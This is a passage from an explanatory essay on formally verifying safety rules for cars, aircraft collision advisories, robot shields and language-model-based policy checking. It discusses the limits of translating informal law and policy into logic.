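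Their model leaves out tyre friction, and they did not prove the rules for sideways movement, which are harder to prove because a car can change its sideways direction without stopping first. They also showed how to translate a proven controller into Python without losing the guarantee, as long as rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic don't matter.

A full set of driving rules would need many more proofs. Hasuo explains that each kind of scene, such as a junction or a car cutting in, needs its own condition and response, and that there are a huge number of scenes. But once a rule is proved, it stays proved and can be useful for decades. That is a great advantage over XCON's constantly changing rules, although new brakes or tyres could still make the parameters out of date.

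*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) makes verification more manageable by dividing a complex scene into parts, proving a rule for each and combining the results. Its logic can also include a goal, such as stopping at a particular place, which matters because a car can satisfy a specification that covers only safety by staying parked.

### Checking advice to pilots

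With RSS, researchers wrote the rule and its proof together. Engineers can also use proofs to look for faults in an existing system, as they did with ACAS X. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, which has warned airline pilots of possible collisions for decades. If another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

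The collision-avoidance system looks up its advice to pilots in an enormous table of scores. People wrote a model of how aircraft move and chose the penalties, including a large one for a near-collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. An optimisation program then used the model and penalties to calculate the scores. Nobody could read through the whole table to check that it was safe.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore worked out separate conditions for safe advice. They required that no other aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. For each kind of advice, they described the positions and speeds from which a pilot who followed it would meet this requirement, and proved the description correct in KeYmaera X.

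For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, straight towards each other, closing at 1,000 feet per second. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The proof assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of $g$, the acceleration due to gravity. That pilot's aircraft will be 100 feet higher after about 10.6 seconds, so the advice is safe only if the two aircraft start at least 11,000 feet (3.4 km) apart. If the pilot takes seven seconds to respond, the two must start another 2,000 feet apart.

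The researchers then compared the table with their conditions at 648 billion combinations of position, speed and earlier advice, which took a cluster of ten computers about eight days. They found cases where ACAS X gave advice that failed the safety condition even though other advice would have met it. Not all of these cases were dangerous, because the conditions guarantee safety but are sometimes stricter than necessary. To avoid flagging harmless early warnings, they also proved conditions for advice that is safe only if the system can strengthen or reverse it later.

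According to *Formal verification of ACAS X, an industrial airborne collision avoidance system*, this checking was part of the system's development, so the engineers could use the findings. In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues later presented the proven conditions for an independent evaluation of the final version.

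The comparison used exact positions, whereas real sensors make errors. It covered only the points stored in the table, but ACAS X also estimates scores for situations between those points. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

They also assumed that the other aircraft would fly straight at a constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. They proved conditions under which one pilot can always avoid a collision, whatever the other does within certain limits. Some limits are unavoidable because no strategy can guarantee escape from a much more agile aircraft.

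The assumption that pilots follow the advice can fail too. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed conflicting instructions from an air traffic controller.

### Shielding

Neural networks that learn by trial and error pose a further difficulty, because people can rarely prove much about what they will do. Shielding adds a separate program, the shield, which blocks unsafe actions before they take effect, without changing the network. Marra and colleagues contrast this with penalties in training, which encourage safe behaviour but still allow unsafe actions when the reward is high enough. A shield can also operate during training, when the actions a network tries could otherwise hurt someone.

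To build a shield, an engineer writes a model of how each action can change the situation and marks the states that must never occur. A program then works backwards:

1. It starts with all the states that are not already forbidden.
2. It removes any state from which every available action could lead to a forbidden or removed state.
3. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.
4. In use, the shield permits only actions that are certain, according to the model, to lead to one of the remaining states.

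Suppose a delivery robot is moving towards the edge of a loading dock. At each step, it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same, and it then moves a number of squares equal to its new speed. Its speed is 3, and three squares are left before the edge.

| Action | Next position | What can happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 4 | Over the edge | |
| Stay at 3 | Last square, at speed 3 | Even with braking, it moves two more squares and falls |
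| Slow to 2 | One square left, at speed 2 | It slows to 1, then stops on the last square |

The shield permits only braking. A check of only the next step would also have allowed the robot to keep its speed, after which it could not have stopped in time.

This guarantee depends on accurate perception and an accurate model. If the camera reports three squares when there are only two, the robot brakes as instructed and still falls. If the floor is wet and the brakes have no effect for one step, it falls even if the camera is right. The engineer could include wet floors in the model, but the shield would then make the robot slow down earlier, even on dry days. Marra and colleagues note that uncertainty may require a probabilistic guarantee, and that looking further ahead can greatly increase computation.

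Cars can use RSS in much the same way. Hasuo describes an arrangement in which a complex controller normally drives and a simple one takes over when an RSS condition is about to fail. The proof covers only the simple controller and the switch, so the complex one can contain any neural network. In scenes for which nobody has proved a rule, the complex controller drives without a proven guarantee of safety. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) adds that the switch should return control to the complex controller only when the condition holds by a comfortable margin.

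A program can also monitor the model itself. Strauss and Mitsch automatically derived monitors that compare each change in the cars' movements with what the proven model allows. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step too long, and the monitor warned early enough that braking would have prevented the crash. A monitor can also detect when the front car brakes harder than the model allows, but by then the gap may already be too short.

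*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same principle to a language model that makes driving decisions. Its developers wrote the traffic rules in formal logic instead of putting them in the prompt, where the model might have misinterpreted them. A separate program checks each proposed action against the rules.

### Rules that language models extract

People wrote the rules in these proofs by hand. Language models could reduce that work by turning laws, manuals and company policies into formal rules. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for driving. A person gives it a goal in English, together with legal and safety principles. A language model lists conditions for reaching the goal, merges those that overlap, and translates them into logic. It also judges which combinations of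 conditions are necessary or sufficient. A solver, a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, is then meant to check the rules for contradictions and breaches of safety requirements.

The experiments covered only the language model's part of this design. The paper reports no solver results and lists automatic conflict detection as future work. The principles came partly from an earlier formalisation of German traffic rules and partly from ChatGPT. The conclusions about which conditions are necessary or sufficient are therefore unproved outputs of a language model.

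Some of the sets of conditions that the system classed as sufficient are not. It produced two such sets for the goal of keeping a constant speed on a motorway. One requires control of the vehicle, a legal speed, good tyre grip and no sudden changes in traffic, but it doesn't require the road to be free of obstacles. These conditions could all hold with a lorry blocking the lane, because a lorry that has been standing there for an hour is not a sudden change in traffic.

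The translations into logic have similar problems. For the goal of merging into heavy traffic, one condition was that there must be enough distance from other vehicles. The model translated this as

$$\text{not dense}(x) \Rightarrow \text{safe gap in front}(x) \text{ and safe gap behind}(x)$$

This formula means that every car in light traffic has safe gaps around it, which is false if another car is two metres behind it on an otherwise empty road. It also doesn't cover heavy traffic, which the goal was about. The model translated "driver maintains control of the vehicle" as a rule that a car with safe gaps will not collide if it stays in its lane. This rule doesn't cover merging, because a merging car has to change lanes.

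A solver would find no contradiction between these two formulas, and would correctly deduce from them that a car in light traffic can't have a collision if it stays in its lane. Rehan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models would probably translate more accurately. But a consistency check would not reveal which translations were still wrong.

Amazon offers a commercial service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks. According to its documentation, a customer uploads a document, such as a policy on parental leave, and the service extracts variables and logical rules for the customer to review and test. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables. A solver then checks the answer against the rules. Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99%.

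Let $R$ be the rules, $F$ the facts in the question and $C$ the chatbot's conclusion. Two questions to a solver are enough to classify the answer:

| Can $R$, $F$ and $C$ all be true? | Can $R$, $F$ and not-$C$ all be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The conclusion follows from the rules |
| No | Yes | The conclusion contradicts the rules |
| Yes | Yes | The rules don't settle the question |
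| No | No | The rules and facts contradict each other |

Suppose a policy grants leave after twelve months of *continuous* service, but the extracted rule counts only total months. An employee has worked for 14 months with a long break in the middle, and the chatbot tells her that she qualifies. The solver confirms that this follows from the rule, but under the policy she is not entitled to the leave.

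### Who checks the translation

Nobody can prove that a formula means the same as an informal sentence, because a proof needs both to be stated formally. Hasuo acknowledges that the RSS proof shows only that a car following the RSS distance will avoid hitting the car in front. It doesn't show that the car is driving *responsibly*, because the principles of responsible driving are written in ordinary English.

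German traffic law provides a real example. It requires drivers to keep a distance that is generally large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* uses this formula for that distance, written here with the same symbols as before:

$$d = v_r\rho + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

With the figures from the first example, this gives 35 metres, compared with 43 for RSS. RSS requires more because it allows for the rear car accelerating before it reacts. Both formulas are reasonable readings of the law. A theorem prover can confirm that RSS is stricter, but not which formula a German court would accept. The word "generally" in the law also permits exceptions, and neither formula contains any.

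A formal rule sometimes permits an answer that its author would reject. Marra and colleagues describe a network that receives three pictures of digits and must label them so that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule every time by labelling all the pictures as 0. This is a reasoning shortcut, and a proof that the network obeys the rule would not exclude it. Marra and colleagues conclude that symbols must have compatible meanings for the person who writes a specification and the system that carries it out.

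Mistranslations are easier to find by testing concrete cases than by reading formulas. For the rule about light traffic, a solver will report a contradiction as soon as someone tests the case of a car on an empty road with another close behind it. People who know the law or the policy can supply such cases without learning any logic, and the solver can show them what the rules imply in each. The method finds only mistakes that somebody thinks to test for, a limit it shares with McCarthy's list of things that can go wrong with a boat.

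Another method is to translate a document several times and compare the results. According to its documentation, Amazon's service has several language models translate each exchange and flags cases where they disagree. Disagreement is a useful sign that the text is ambiguous, but agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, because models with similar training may all overlook the word "continuous". The frequent mistranslation of competition geometry problems into Lean is another reason for caution, because those problems are much more precise than most laws.

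A short specification is easier to check than a long program. An expert can examine the RSS distance in an afternoon, find that it fails when the rear car has better brakes, and correct it, whereas reviewing all the software that controls a car would take far more work. But the proof covers only the part of the system that the specification describes. According to Marra and colleagues, researchers have yet to establish when guarantees about separate components extend to the whole system, including its neural networks and the ordinary software that connects them.
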